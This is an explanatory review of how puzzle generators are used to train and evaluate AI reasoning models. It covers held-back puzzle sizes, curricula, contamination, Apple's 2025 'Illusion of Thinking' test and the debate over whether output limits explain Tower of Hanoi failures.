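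Eight people is only one more than the training maximum, so the result is weak evidence about puzzles with 12 or 20. Adding people also does not always make a puzzle harder for a model. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that had no special training in this experiment, solved 73 percent of three-person puzzles and 83 percent of eight-person puzzles, but OpenAI's o1, another reasoning model, fell from 83 percent with two people to 20 percent with eight.

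*Logic-RL* also used the memorization score to compare reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers. Fine-tuning improved test accuracy slightly while the memorization score rose quickly. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy much more, with little or no increase in memorization. This supports the view that the model was learning a method, although both the original and the changed puzzles were within the range of sizes used in training.

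### What new puzzles measure after training

A generator that supplies training puzzles and a program that rewards correct answers together form a training environment. The knights-and-knaves generator has become a common choice. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) follows *Logic-RL* and uses the puzzles to test a change to the training algorithm. *Sharpness-Guided Group Relative Policy Optimization via Probability Shaping* (2025) also trains on puzzles with three to seven people and reports accuracy for each puzzle size.

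After a model has trained on one type of puzzle, its score on new puzzles of the same sizes mainly measures how well that training worked. Such scores are useful for comparing training methods but can mislead when used to compare models. The model in *Logic-RL* solved 80 percent of seven-person puzzles, compared with 30 percent for o1, but it had just practised on thousands of these puzzles, so the result does not show that it reasons better in general.

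In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) present a library of more than 100 generators. They argue that generating puzzles removes concerns about memorization because no two instances are identical. Their claim cannot hold for very small puzzles, which may have only a few hundred versions. Even when every instance is new, a model can learn the patterns the generator tends to produce.

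A puzzle generator used for training is still partly useful as a test if larger sizes are held back. In *Logic-RL*, the eight-person puzzles could be used to test whether the practised method worked for a larger group. Because the rules and the style of the statements were the same as in training, the researchers needed other problems to test whether reasoning had improved more broadly, and they used problems from mathematics competitions.

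A held-back size is informative only if the developer chooses the training range in advance, records it and keeps to it in every stage of training. The developer also shouldn't use the larger puzzles to choose a checkpoint. The record should include the number of logical operators in a statement as well as the number of people, because *Logic-RL* describes both as settings that make these puzzles harder. If the eight-person test puzzles also had more complicated statements than the training puzzles, a low score could come from either change.

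### Curricula that raise the size during training

A curriculum, which starts with easy puzzles and moves on to harder ones, can still leave larger puzzles for testing. *Logic-RL* compared training on puzzles with three people, then four, and so on up to seven, with mixing those sizes from the start. The curriculum gave slightly higher scores partway through training, but the difference was too small to matter much in practice. Both versions stopped at seven people, so eight-person puzzles were still held back for testing.

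Larger puzzles are harder to hold back for testing when the training curriculum has no upper limit. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 training environments with adjustable difficulty. Each environment starts at level 0, and the program raises its highest level by one whenever the model solves at least 90 percent of the problems at that level. In a run with 256 environments, the highest levels after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12. Level 10 problems would therefore be unseen in some environments and practised in others, and the highest levels could change with more training or a different model.

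A fixed limit on training size allows a fairer test, because the model can master the largest training size before it faces anything larger. A developer could instead record the final level in each environment and test above it. But the program stops raising the level when the model no longer reaches 90 percent, so a test just above the final level begins where the model is already struggling. Environments that remain at level 0 are even less useful, since the model has not mastered their easiest problems.

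However, a model can stop improving if its training problems never get harder. Zeng and colleagues trained a model to sort lists and multiply numbers, with longer lists and more digits at higher levels. When they restricted training to levels 0 and 1, the model eventually solved every problem and stopped improving. Their training algorithm compares successful and failed attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from problems it always solves. Raising the level as the model improved gave better results on a test that covered levels 0 to 19. But the model trained this way had practised on some of the harder levels, so its better results don't show that it extrapolated better.

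Zeng and colleagues instead held back 50 whole environments from training and tested models on 2,500 problems from them. Accuracy rose as they increased the number of training environments from 1 to 4, 16 and 256. This measures whether training on some tasks helps with others, not whether a method works on larger puzzles. They trained their final models on all 400 environments, including the 50 previously held back, and tested them on outside benchmarks.

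Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backward, using a curriculum that began with three-letter words and increased the length whenever performance stayed above 70 percent over 20 training steps. This model did better than one trained on all lengths from the start, even on the longest words. The result shows extrapolation only if the curriculum had not reached the longest words, because otherwise the model had practised on every length in the test.

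### Larger puzzles in other training data

A developer who limits puzzle size in one training dataset can break that limit by adding another. The 2024 study of memorization used 1,000 eight-person puzzles for training, and its data is public. Anyone who combined that data with the *Logic-RL* training set could no longer treat eight people as a held-back size.

Pre-training data is harder to check because it may include puzzles from books and websites. One partial check is to test the model before fine-tuning. Qwen scored 1 percent on puzzles with eight people, so pre-training alone had not made it good at these puzzles. It may still have seen some large ones, and fine-tuning may have made that knowledge easier to use.

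### Patterns that work at every size

Some puzzles can be solved at any size with a short rule, such as the binary rule for the Tower of Hanoi. If a model trained only on small versions of such a puzzle solves larger ones, it has extrapolated, but this is not evidence that it can search through more possibilities.

Many knights-and-knaves puzzles have shortcuts that reduce the need for search, even though each extra person doubles the number of possible assignments. In the two-person example, Jacob's claim that he and Oliver are the same kind proves that Oliver is a knight, whether Jacob is a knight or a knave. The same reasoning works whenever one person makes this claim about another, however many people are on the island.

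*SortedRL* (2026), a paper on speeding up reinforcement learning, includes a three-person puzzle that begins the same way and can be solved without guessing. Michael says that he and Ethan are the same kind, so Ethan is a knight. Zoey says that she or Ethan is a knight, which is true, so she is a knight. Ethan says that Michael is a knave if and only if Zoey is a knave. Since Ethan tells the truth and Zoey is a knight, Michael is a knight too.

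A five-person example from the 2024 study has an even easier starting point. Isabella says that Alexander is a knight if and only if Alexander is a knave, which is impossible, so she is a knave. Alexander and David both say that she is a knight, David as part of a longer statement, so both are knaves. Aurora says that David is a knight, so she is a knave. Zoey says that Aurora is a knave if and only if Isabella is a knight. Only the first half is true, so Zoey is a knave. The study's solution to this puzzle has 13 steps and includes an assumption that turns out to be wrong.

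Some puzzles are harder. In a five-person example from *Logic-RL*, no single statement is enough to identify anyone, and the natural approach is to assume that one person is a knight and look for a contradiction. These examples are too few to show how common shortcuts are. A researcher could measure this by running a program that makes direct deductions but never guesses, and could then report a model's scores separately for the puzzles that the program cannot finish. If the model did well only on the puzzles that the program can finish, its success on eight-person puzzles would be weaker evidence of a general method.

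### Held-back difficulty in other collections

There are many puzzle generators, but relatively few direct comparisons between trained and held-back difficulty. One comes from *Wan-R1* (2026), which trains a model to produce videos of a path through a maze. After reinforcement learning on easy mazes only, the model reached 68.4 percent precision on hard, irregular mazes, compared with 5.8 percent for the baseline. These figures measure precision, not the share of mazes solved, but they still show that training on easy mazes can help considerably with harder ones.

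The same paper also tests mazes with new visual textures and mazes of different types. These tests are useful because the earlier maze networks extrapolated well to larger grids but failed when the mazes had loops or open starts.

The main training experiments in *Reasoning Gym* test models on tasks left out of training, rather than on difficulty levels left out of training. For example, Stojanovski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on tasks about algorithms and tested it on algebra, where its accuracy rose from 24 to 53 percent. They compared difficulty levels mainly in a separate test of existing models. The table shows how much the reported accuracy of two reasoning models dropped from easy to hard settings.

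| Type of task | o3-mini | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 71.9% | 61.8% |
| Graphs | 33.8% | 29.6% |
| Geometry | 33.1% | 11.8% |
| Algorithms | 25.6% | 27.9% |

Stojanovski and colleagues conclude that the models have shallow abilities and may be applying solution templates they recognize. The drops are consistent with this, but occasional mistakes in longer solutions could also cause them. The developers of these models have not published which difficulty levels their training covered, so the test is not a true difficulty split. Apple's 2025 test of reasoning models on four puzzles has the same limitation.

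## Apple's 2025 test of reasoning models on four puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple gave reasoning models four puzzles (the Tower of Hanoi, checker jumping, Blocks World and river crossing) and made each one larger until the models failed. They tested models that other developers had already trained and did not train any themselves. They concluded in *The Illusion of Thinking* that these models still fail to develop general problem-solving abilities. The paper reached a wide audience and started a dispute about what the failures meant.

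### Why the researchers used puzzles

Researchers had mostly compared reasoning models with ordinary language models on mathematics problems. Shojaee and colleagues began the same way, giving both kinds of model the same total number of tokens. Ordinary models write shorter answers, so they could make more attempts, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The two kinds did about equally well on MATH-500, a standard set of problems. Reasoning models did slightly better on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and had a larger lead on the 2025 AIME.

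This pattern may have arisen because reasoning helps more on harder problems, or because the older problems leaked into the training data, where ordinary models could memorize the answers. Human contestants scored higher in 2025 than in 2024, which suggests that the 2025 problems were easier, yet the models did worse on them. The researchers saw this as a possible sign that the older problems had leaked. They turned to puzzles because they could set the size exactly, check every move and, they hoped, avoid problems that the models had already seen.

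### How the test worked

Each prompt gave the rules, a worked example, the required answer format and one puzzle to solve. The model had to answer with a complete list of moves, without running code. The instructions also required it to write out the complete list whenever it considered a solution in its reasoning, which uses up tokens quickly on puzzles with long solutions. The researchers allowed Claude and the DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per response. A simulator then checked each answer.

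The researchers mainly compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without a long chain of reasoning, and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek V3, an ordinary model built on the same base. They chose these models because their reasoning is visible. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini at two levels of reasoning effort, and a smaller open model trained to imitate R1.

Apple's researchers collected 25 responses from each model at each puzzle size. The start and goal follow a fixed pattern, so all 25 were attempts at the same puzzle. With 25 attempts, a score near 50 percent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail all 25 attempts in about 7 percent of such tests, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model can never solve the puzzle.

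The researchers also removed responses that did not follow the required format, which can leave fewer than 25 responses. For example, R1 scored 18.2 percent at eight disks, which would match 4 successes in 22 attempts but can't come from 25 attempts.

Some of the smallest sizes are uninformative because a model could solve them by copying the answer from a worked example in its prompt. The Hanoi example is a full solution for three disks, with the same starting and target pegs as in the test. The river-crossing example solves the puzzle for two pairs, and the checker-jumping example solves it for one checker of each colour.

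### Where accuracy collapsed

Shojaee and colleagues found that on small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On large puzzles, both kinds scored at or near zero, even when the ordinary models got extra attempts so that they used as many tokens as the reasoning models.

The table shows the sizes at which the researchers located the collapse.

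| Puzzle | Size at collapse | Shortest solution at that size |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 8 disks for Claude, 9 for R1 | 255 and 511 moves |
| Blocks World | 30 blocks | at least 45 moves |
| Checker jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 moves |
| River crossing | 3 pairs, with a boat for two | 11 moves |

The Blocks World puzzle with 30 blocks takes at least 45 moves. In the researchers' setup, half of the blocks start in the stack where all 30 must end up, but the wrong block is at the bottom, so all 15 have to leave the stack and return. That takes at least two moves each, and the other 15 blocks need at least one move each.

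Accuracy often fell well before the collapse. R1, for example, solved only 44 percent of its attempts at four blocks, although its accuracy did not reach zero until 30 blocks.

Solution length alone does not explain the sizes in the table. Models solved Hanoi puzzles that take around 100 moves in more than half of their attempts, yet consistently failed at river-crossing and checker-jumping puzzles with far shorter solutions. Within each puzzle, accuracy fell as solutions got longer. The researchers therefore use size mainly to follow a model's behaviour within one puzzle, not to compare different puzzles.

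The researchers also used the simulator to check the candidate solutions in Claude's reasoning. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then went on to consider wrong ones. They call this "overthinking", though in the maze experiments that word meant that extra iterations made a network's answer worse. On medium-sized puzzles, the correct solutions tended to come late, after several wrong ones. In Hanoi puzzles with eight or more disks, almost none of the candidates were correct.

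Some of the overthinking may have come from the prompt. In one published example, Claude solved a two-disk Hanoi puzzle correctly and then repeated the same solution six times. While repeating it, Claude twice wrote that the goal description seemed incomplete or ambiguous, which gave it a reason to keep checking.

### Less reasoning on the hardest puzzles

The reasoning models at first wrote more reasoning as the puzzles got harder, but near the size where accuracy collapsed, they began to write less. The decline was sharpest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. Most responses were well below the output limit, so the models could have continued. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models have a fundamental limit on how well they can scale up their reasoning for harder problems.

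Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who reran part of the Hanoi test, gives a simpler explanation. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that a full solution would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then listed moves without working them out. Chan thinks the model used fewer tokens because it had judged the task too long to do by hand, which he considers a sign of good judgment.

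Chan's explanation fits the decline on large Hanoi puzzles, and it shows that we can't tell from a token count why a model stopped. It is less convincing in general. The decline was steepest in o3-mini, whereas Chan's observation concerns Claude. The researchers also saw the same rise and fall in most of their experiments, but the length of the answer is a good reason to give up only when the solution is long. On other puzzles, a model might stop because it mistakenly treats the puzzle as solved, or because its training didn't reward very long reasoning. Reading the responses would help distinguish these causes.

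### Supplying the algorithm

To separate failures of planning from failures of execution, the researchers added pseudocode for the recursive Tower of Hanoi algorithm to the prompt. They reasoned that following an algorithm should take much less work than discovering one. But accuracy did not improve, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

Iman Mirzadeh, one of the paper's lead authors, told the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus that the models only had to follow the steps. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, Marcus quotes him as concluding that the models' process "is not logical and intelligent".

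Chan points out that the models could already state the algorithm when asked, so putting it in the prompt gave them nothing new. This mostly agrees with the researchers' result, since on both accounts the models had a correct method for Hanoi but failed to carry it out over hundreds of moves. Chan and the researchers disagree about whether such a failure shows a lack of reasoning or only a lack of reliability.

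The choice of algorithm may also matter. To follow the recursive algorithm step by step, a model has to keep track of many unfinished subproblems, while moving the smallest disk on every other turn requires little more than knowing the current position. In experiments by Malach and colleagues, how far a network extrapolated depended on which of two correct Hanoi procedures it had learned, so a different algorithm in Apple's prompt might have helped more.

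The researchers later repeated the test on checker jumping, because models were less likely to have memorized an algorithm for it. They again found no meaningful improvement. They describe this test too as requiring only execution, but the algorithm they supplied searches for the right moves by trying the possible ones one after another and backing up when it gets stuck.

With four checkers of each colour, the first path explored under these instructions slides all four red checkers one cell to the right. The empty cell is then at the left end with two red checkers beside it, and no checker can move. A model following the instructions would therefore still have to search, remember which paths had failed, and leave them out of its final answer. The result is weak evidence that models cannot follow a simple procedure for this puzzle.

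*LEAD* (2026) uses a better design for this purpose. Its prompts give the optimal strategy for both Hanoi and checker jumping, and the model has to write the new position after every move. In one condition, the model receives only the current position and makes one move at a time. A wrong move in that condition must come from misapplying the strategy or misreading the position, because the model has no earlier moves to keep track of. Apple's prompts asked for a list of moves without the positions, so a wrong move could also come from losing track of earlier moves.

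### The unknown training range

Apple's researchers chose the test sizes but did not know the training sizes, so their test is not a true size split. Suppose a reasoning model fails at the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. If its developer trained it on puzzles with three to seven disks, it has failed to extrapolate by one disk. If the training puzzles had up to ten disks, the failure is not one of extrapolation, because eight disks is within the training range. If the model was not trained to solve the puzzle but its training data included web pages about it, there may be no clear line between familiar and unfamiliar sizes.

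These training ranges are realistic. The Reasoning Gym library of Stojanovski and colleagues generates Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 7 disks at its easier setting and 5 to 10 at its harder one. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a language model trained on about 37,000 puzzles from 96 of the library's tasks. The models Apple tested came out in early 2025, before either paper, so neither paper shows what those models had trained on. But many newer models may have trained on ten-disk puzzles, so repeating Apple's test on them could mean testing them on sizes they have already trained on.

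DeepSeek's description of its training data doesn't show whether its logic examples included Hanoi puzzles, or how many disks any such puzzles had. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) counts 10,395 logic examples among about 805,000 examples used in one stage of fine-tuning, and gives textbooks and online repositories as their source. The logic examples average about 2,700 tokens, so solutions with a thousand moves were probably rare among them. Pre-training or other stages could still have included such solutions.

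Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river-crossing puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. The Apple researchers suggest that river-crossing examples with more than two pairs are scarce on the web, so the models had probably been trained on few of them. This is plausible, but it weakens their claim that puzzles avoid contamination. If web examples help explain why models do well on Hanoi, then the Hanoi scores partly measure exposure to those examples.

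Chan disputes that solutions are scarce. Solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia, but under older names such as "jealous husbands" and "missionaries and cannibals". He found that the models seemed to do much better when the prompt used one of those names. If this holds up, the models' training text included solutions, but the models often failed to connect them with a puzzle about actors and agents. Training text would then still affect the scores, though not for the reason the researchers gave.

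Some of Apple's findings hold regardless of which puzzle sizes the models trained on. Claude rarely completed an eight-disk puzzle with this prompt and these settings, which mattered to anyone relying on it for such a task. The comparison between Claude with and without reasoning is also fairly sound, because both versions come from the same model and share most of its training data. It shows that reasoning helped at medium sizes, but not whether reasoning helped Claude find a general method or recall solutions it had already learned.

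### Marcus's conclusions and Chan's objection

Marcus presented the paper as support for an argument he has made since 1998, that neural networks generalize within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. He pointed out that Claude scored below 80 percent at seven disks and almost never succeeded at eight, although a conventional program solves such puzzles easily. He concluded that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of leading to artificial general intelligence, AI that can handle the full range of tasks people can.

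Marcus's post helped bring the paper to non-specialists. He wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that well over 150,000 people had read the post, and the Guardian published an adaptation of it. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) found the results less significant, and saw the paper as a more thorough example of the many trick questions that expose failings in language models.

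Apple's test does not establish whether eight-disk Hanoi lies outside the models' training data, which weakens Marcus's main argument that models break down beyond that data. Marcus notes that programs for solving Hanoi are freely available on the web, so the general method was probably in the training data even if eight-disk solutions were not. The failures may then come from difficulty in applying a familiar method over many steps, which is not quite the weakness he describes.

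His warning about easy tests has better support. He writes that a model that solves Hanoi with four disks can lead people to think it has a general solution when it does not. In Apple's tests, Claude did very well at five disks and almost always failed at eight. The warning applies whether the model lacks a general method or executes one unreliably, because a user who needs the eight-disk solution gets a wrong answer either way.

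Marcus also considers the objection that many people would make mistakes with eight disks. He replies that people invented computers to do such tasks reliably, and that general AI should combine human adaptability with a computer's precision. Chan doubts he could write out 1,023 moves by hand without an error, but says he would write a program instead, as current models can. A model that can run code would have the reliability Marcus asks for.

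In the revised paper, the Apple researchers defend their decision not to allow code. Standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one would be little evidence that a model understands the problem. They compare the test to an exam in which students must work out integrals by hand, although software could do it instantly. This is a fair reason to forbid code when the aim is to study how a model carries out steps. Forbidding code also means the test doesn't measure how well an AI system with ordinary software tools can solve the puzzles.

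Chan objects more broadly to drawing general conclusions about reasoning from a few simple puzzles. He grants that models may be unable to carry out thousands of steps by hand without error, but considers this very different from being unable to reason in a general way. He argues that people also rely on learned rules of thumb, so what matters is how well a model's rules transfer to problems people care about. In his view, someone who claims a fundamental limit should offer a proof or strong evidence from many tasks, explain why models do well elsewhere, and give reasons to expect the limit to last.

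He places the paper in a long line of similar claims. In the late 1960s, for example, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a neural network with a single layer cannot compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Networks with more layers can compute it, so the proof was correct but did not apply to the networks that researchers built later.

Chan is right that the four puzzles cannot support a general conclusion about reasoning. The researchers acknowledge that their puzzles cover only a narrow part of reasoning, but they still suggest in their conclusion that current approaches may face fundamental barriers. The failures still matter, because many useful tasks require a long series of correct steps, and a model that cannot tell when it has gone wrong will be unreliable at them. How strongly Apple's results show this weakness depends on why the models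 failed on each puzzle.

### What the revised version changed

The researchers revised the paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, adding replies to their critics and a third pair of models, QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B. The new pair lets others repeat the comparison on models smaller than DeepSeek's. The main conclusions stayed the same, and the abstract still reports a complete collapse of accuracy.

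They also removed Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, after critics pointed out that the largest solutions would not fit within the output limit. They argue that the limit does not explain the remaining failures, because the first wrong move usually comes long before it (see "Whether output limits explain the Tower of Hanoi failures"). *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), a follow-up study, avoids the issue by testing Hanoi only up to eight disks.

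Critics also argued that because models choose tokens randomly, a long answer is almost certain to contain a mistake. The researchers responded by running R1 with this randomness turned off, and its accuracy still collapsed (see "How single errors add up over long solutions").

For river crossing, Apple's researchers dropped the puzzles with six or more pairs, which can't be solved with the three-person boat they had used. They kept the smaller puzzles and pointed out that most models already failed at three pairs, which can be solved (see "River crossing and the unsolvable instances").

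## Whether output limits explain the Tower of Hanoi failures

A model fails the Tower of Hanoi if it runs out of room before it finishes listing the moves, even if every move so far is right. The list doubles with each added disk, so it eventually exceeds any output limit. Critics of Apple's test argued that this was why accuracy collapsed. A token count shows that Apple's limit made 13 disks impossible but left ample room for 8, the size at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet began to fail almost every time. Researchers then debated whether models cut long answers short even when they have room left, and several groups tested models on a few moves at a time.

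### The length of a complete answer

Shojaee and colleagues required models to write each move as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. At about 10 tokens per move, a complete list of moves for N disks takes about 10 × (2^N − 1) tokens. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per response, including reasoning.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for one complete list | Complete lists that fit in 64,000 tokens |
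|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 50 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 25 |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 12 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,047 | 20,470 | 3 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 1 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0 |

The last column matters because Apple's prompt told models to write out the complete list whenever they considered a solution in their reasoning. A model that follows this instruction writes the list at least twice, once while reasoning and once in its answer. At 12 disks, two copies take about 82,000 tokens, so a model could finish only by ignoring the instruction. The revised paper keeps the 12-disk puzzles, but a failure there is weak evidence about a model's ability.

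The exact number of tokens per move makes little difference, because doubling it reduces the largest puzzle whose solution fits within the output limit by only one disk. At 5 tokens per move, that puzzle has 13 disks. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, assume 8 tokens per move, which puts the move list for 13 disks at 65,528 tokens, just over the limit.

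A model could also use up its tokens by reasoning at length about each move. To reach the limit, it would need about 250 tokens per move with eight disks, but only about 63 with ten. A model that wrote out the position of all ten disks after every move might come close to that, so the limit could stop a very thorough attempt at ten disks. In Apple's experiments, however, most responses ended well below the limit.

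### Two versions of Lawsen's comment

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Opus and Lawsen, 2025) was an early reply. "C. Opus" is Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, which drafted the comment with Alex Lawsen of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Besides discussing the output limit, the comment criticizes Apple for including river-crossing puzzles that have no solution.

The first version, from June 2025, assumed that a model had to write out the full list of moves again at every step. With 5 tokens per move, the total would be

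T(N) ≈ 5(2^N − 1)² + C,

where C covers everything else in the response. Seven disks would then take about 81,000 tokens and eight disks about 325,000. By this formula, a 64,000-token limit allows six disks, and the 100,000 tokens that the comment gives for o3-mini allow seven. (The first version itself gave 7 or 8 disks for the lower limit and 8 for the higher one, slightly more than its formula allows.) If the assumption had been right, the output limit would have explained the entire collapse.

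But Apple asked models for a complete list of moves for each solution they considered, not for each move. Apple's results also contradict the formula. DeepSeek R1 solved 18 percent of its eight-disk attempts, though by the formula each solution would have taken five times as many tokens as the model could write.

The second version withdrew the assumption. It uses about 10 tokens per move and puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 disks, which agrees with the table above. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, from October 2025, repeats the withdrawn formula but reports results that fit it poorly. Its models had only 30,000 tokens for puzzles with up to eight disks, and no response reached that limit.

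The physical output limit does not explain failures at eight disks. In the second version of the explanation, models cut long answers short even when they have room to finish. Opus and Lawsen cite a Twitter user who reran the Hanoi test and got a response that included "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A scoring program would count this as a failure, although the model may have been able to continue correctly.

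This is a reasonable concern, but one quotation doesn't show how often models did this, or at what sizes. The rerun described in the previous section provides better evidence. In it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that puzzles with nine or more disks would take too many tokens. That was wrong for nine disks, at least under Apple's settings, because a nine-disk list takes up only about a twelfth of the 64,000 tokens allowed. The model may have lacked accurate information about its limit, or its training may have favoured short answers.

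Abbreviation is therefore a different explanation from truncation, in which the output limit cuts a response off. Raising the limit would help with truncation, but not when a model stops after 500 tokens because the rest is tedious to write out. A different prompt might help in that case.

### A program instead of a list of moves

To test whether models could solve the puzzle without listing every move, Opus and Lawsen asked them for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. Listing all 32,767 moves would take about 330,000 tokens. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens.

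The comment gives no percentages or number of attempts, and a footnote says the budget did not allow enough trials for a statistically powerful sample. The comment also describes its four models as the same ones Apple tested, but Apple tested only one of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and used o3-mini instead of o3.

The result is easy to believe despite the small sample, because the Hanoi program is a standard textbook example of recursion. For the same reason, it provides little evidence about whether models generalize to larger puzzles. The programs for 3 and 15 disks differ by a single number, so a model that can write one can write the other. A test of generalization to larger puzzles has to give the model more work as the puzzle grows, but here the computer that runs the function does the extra work.

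The program test adds to the evidence that the models had a general method for the puzzle. *LEAD* combines it with Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm did not help, and infers that the models could plan but failed to execute.

*LEAD*'s own Hanoi data complicate that inference. *LEAD* gave OpenAI's o4-mini the optimal strategy and a position, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. Most errors were in choosing the move, and the model usually updated the position correctly for the move it chose. A model can therefore be given the strategy and still misapply it to a particular arrangement of disks. Writing the standard program doesn't require the ability to apply the strategy to a given arrangement, because the program never has to process an unfamiliar one.

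A more informative program test would change the puzzle's rules to create a version with no published solution, then run the resulting program on several sizes. Another option is to ask for only part of the list of moves. *A model of errors in transformers* asks for the first 30 moves of a ten-disk puzzle, which takes about 300 tokens and would take no more with 20 disks, but these moves involve only the five smallest disks. Thirty moves from a random point in the solution, with the position at that point given in the prompt, would almost always include a move of a larger disk, and the answer would be just as short.

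### Where the first errors occur

If the output limit had caused the failures, the failed lists of moves would be correct up to the point where they were cut off. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first error came much earlier. With eight disks, it typically came around move 40 of 255 (another passage in their appendix says 50), about 400 tokens into the list. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, about 1,000 tokens into the list.

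The simulator accepts any legal move, even one that leads away from the solution. The first error in Apple's data is therefore the first illegal move, and the model may have made a wrong but legal move earlier.

Models without a long chain of reasoning had nearly the whole output limit available for the answer, yet they also failed at eight disks and above. At these sizes, they sometimes got further into the list of moves than the reasoning versions did. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the output limit did not cause the failures, which seems right for eight disks.

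The early errors are weaker evidence against the abbreviation argument, because in the rerun Claude judged the full solution too long and then listed moves anyway without working them out. Such a list would probably contain an illegal move early on, and a chart of first errors could not show whether that move came from an unworked list or from a slip in a careful attempt.

One of Apple's stranger findings fits this explanation. Claude sometimes failed before move 50 with 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves with 10. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as inconsistent use of a strategy. It could also mean that the model put less effort into listing the moves when the task seemed less feasible.

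Output limits have less support as an explanation at eight disks, because in the rerun Claude gave up only on puzzles with nine or more disks. In Apple's test, Claude failed almost every eight-disk attempt even though the output limit left room for 25 complete lists of moves. Wrong moves in real attempts are the more likely cause. These errors don't necessarily mean that Claude was bad at choosing moves, because even a low error rate adds up over 255 moves (see "How single errors add up over long solutions").

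### What the format filter did to shortened answers

Apple's researchers removed responses that did not follow the required format, and they do not report how many. Their extraction program searched each response for a list that began with "moves =" or for other bracketed lists. It deleted any comments inside the list and passed the rest to the simulator. An abbreviated answer's effect on the score would have depended on its form.

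If a model explained the algorithm but declined to list any moves, the filter would probably have excluded its response from the accuracy calculation. Such a response would otherwise have counted as a failure, so excluding it can only raise the reported accuracy. The filter therefore did not cause the collapse by discarding refusals.

Now suppose a model listed 50 correct moves and then commented that the pattern continues. The extraction program would have deleted the comment and kept the moves. The simulator would have found no illegal move, but the attempt would have failed because the disks had not reached the target peg. Opus and Lawsen's objection concerns this case. Counting the failed lists that contain no illegal move would show how common it was.

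R1's score at eight disks gives a rough idea of how much the filter could have affected the results. If its 18.2 percent stands for 4 successes in 22 responses, the filter removed three of the 25. R1 would have scored 16 percent if those three were counted as failures and 28 percent if they had all been successes, so it would have failed most attempts either way. Refusals were probably more common with more disks, and the published scores don't allow a similar estimate for those sizes.

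### A few moves at a time

Researchers can remove the output limit as a factor by splitting the solution across many short responses. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, did this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model from Google. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of moves toward the goal. The next prompt started from the resulting position. The researchers tested 3 to 10 disks, with ten trials per size.

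Gemini's success rate fell as Dellibarda Varela and colleagues added disks, and it failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that output limits were not the only reason for the failures Apple had reported. This result is the most direct evidence against the output-limit explanation, because no single response had to be long.

The experiment does not show whether shorter requests helped, because the researchers never asked Gemini for the complete list in one response. They compared its results with results for Claude and R1 that they had estimated from Apple's charts, so both the model and the method differed. The researchers also ran only ten trials per size, and a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail all ten in about 6 percent of such tests.

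Gemini also wrote less per request once the puzzles became too hard. Apple had seen a similar decline, and one explanation was that models gave up because the full answer was so long. That explanation doesn't fit as well here, because Gemini had to give only a few moves per request. But a run that failed early contributed only its first few requests to the average, which may account for part of the decline.

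In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns proposing the next few moves. They did much worse and began to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves to solve. In most trials, they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions indefinitely. They also used more tokens as the puzzles got larger, so they showed no sign of giving up in this version.

Cooperation alone probably does not explain the drop from eight disks to four. Each model in the pair had to work out the current position from the other's recent moves, while the single model received the position in its prompt. A model that lost track of the disks would find it hard to tell whether it was making progress or returning to earlier positions.

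### Moving disks in a simulated puzzle

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 with a program that simulates the puzzle, so the models do not need to keep track of positions. The model moves one disk with a command and receives the new position before it chooses the next move. The program blocks illegal moves, and the prompt includes the full history of the game.

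Under these conditions, Claude's and DeepSeek's success rates collapsed at fewer disks than when the same models wrote the whole solution at once, even though they could not lose an attempt through an illegal move, a misremembered position or a lack of room. The models fell into loops. At eight disks, when they returned to a position, they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40 percent of the time.

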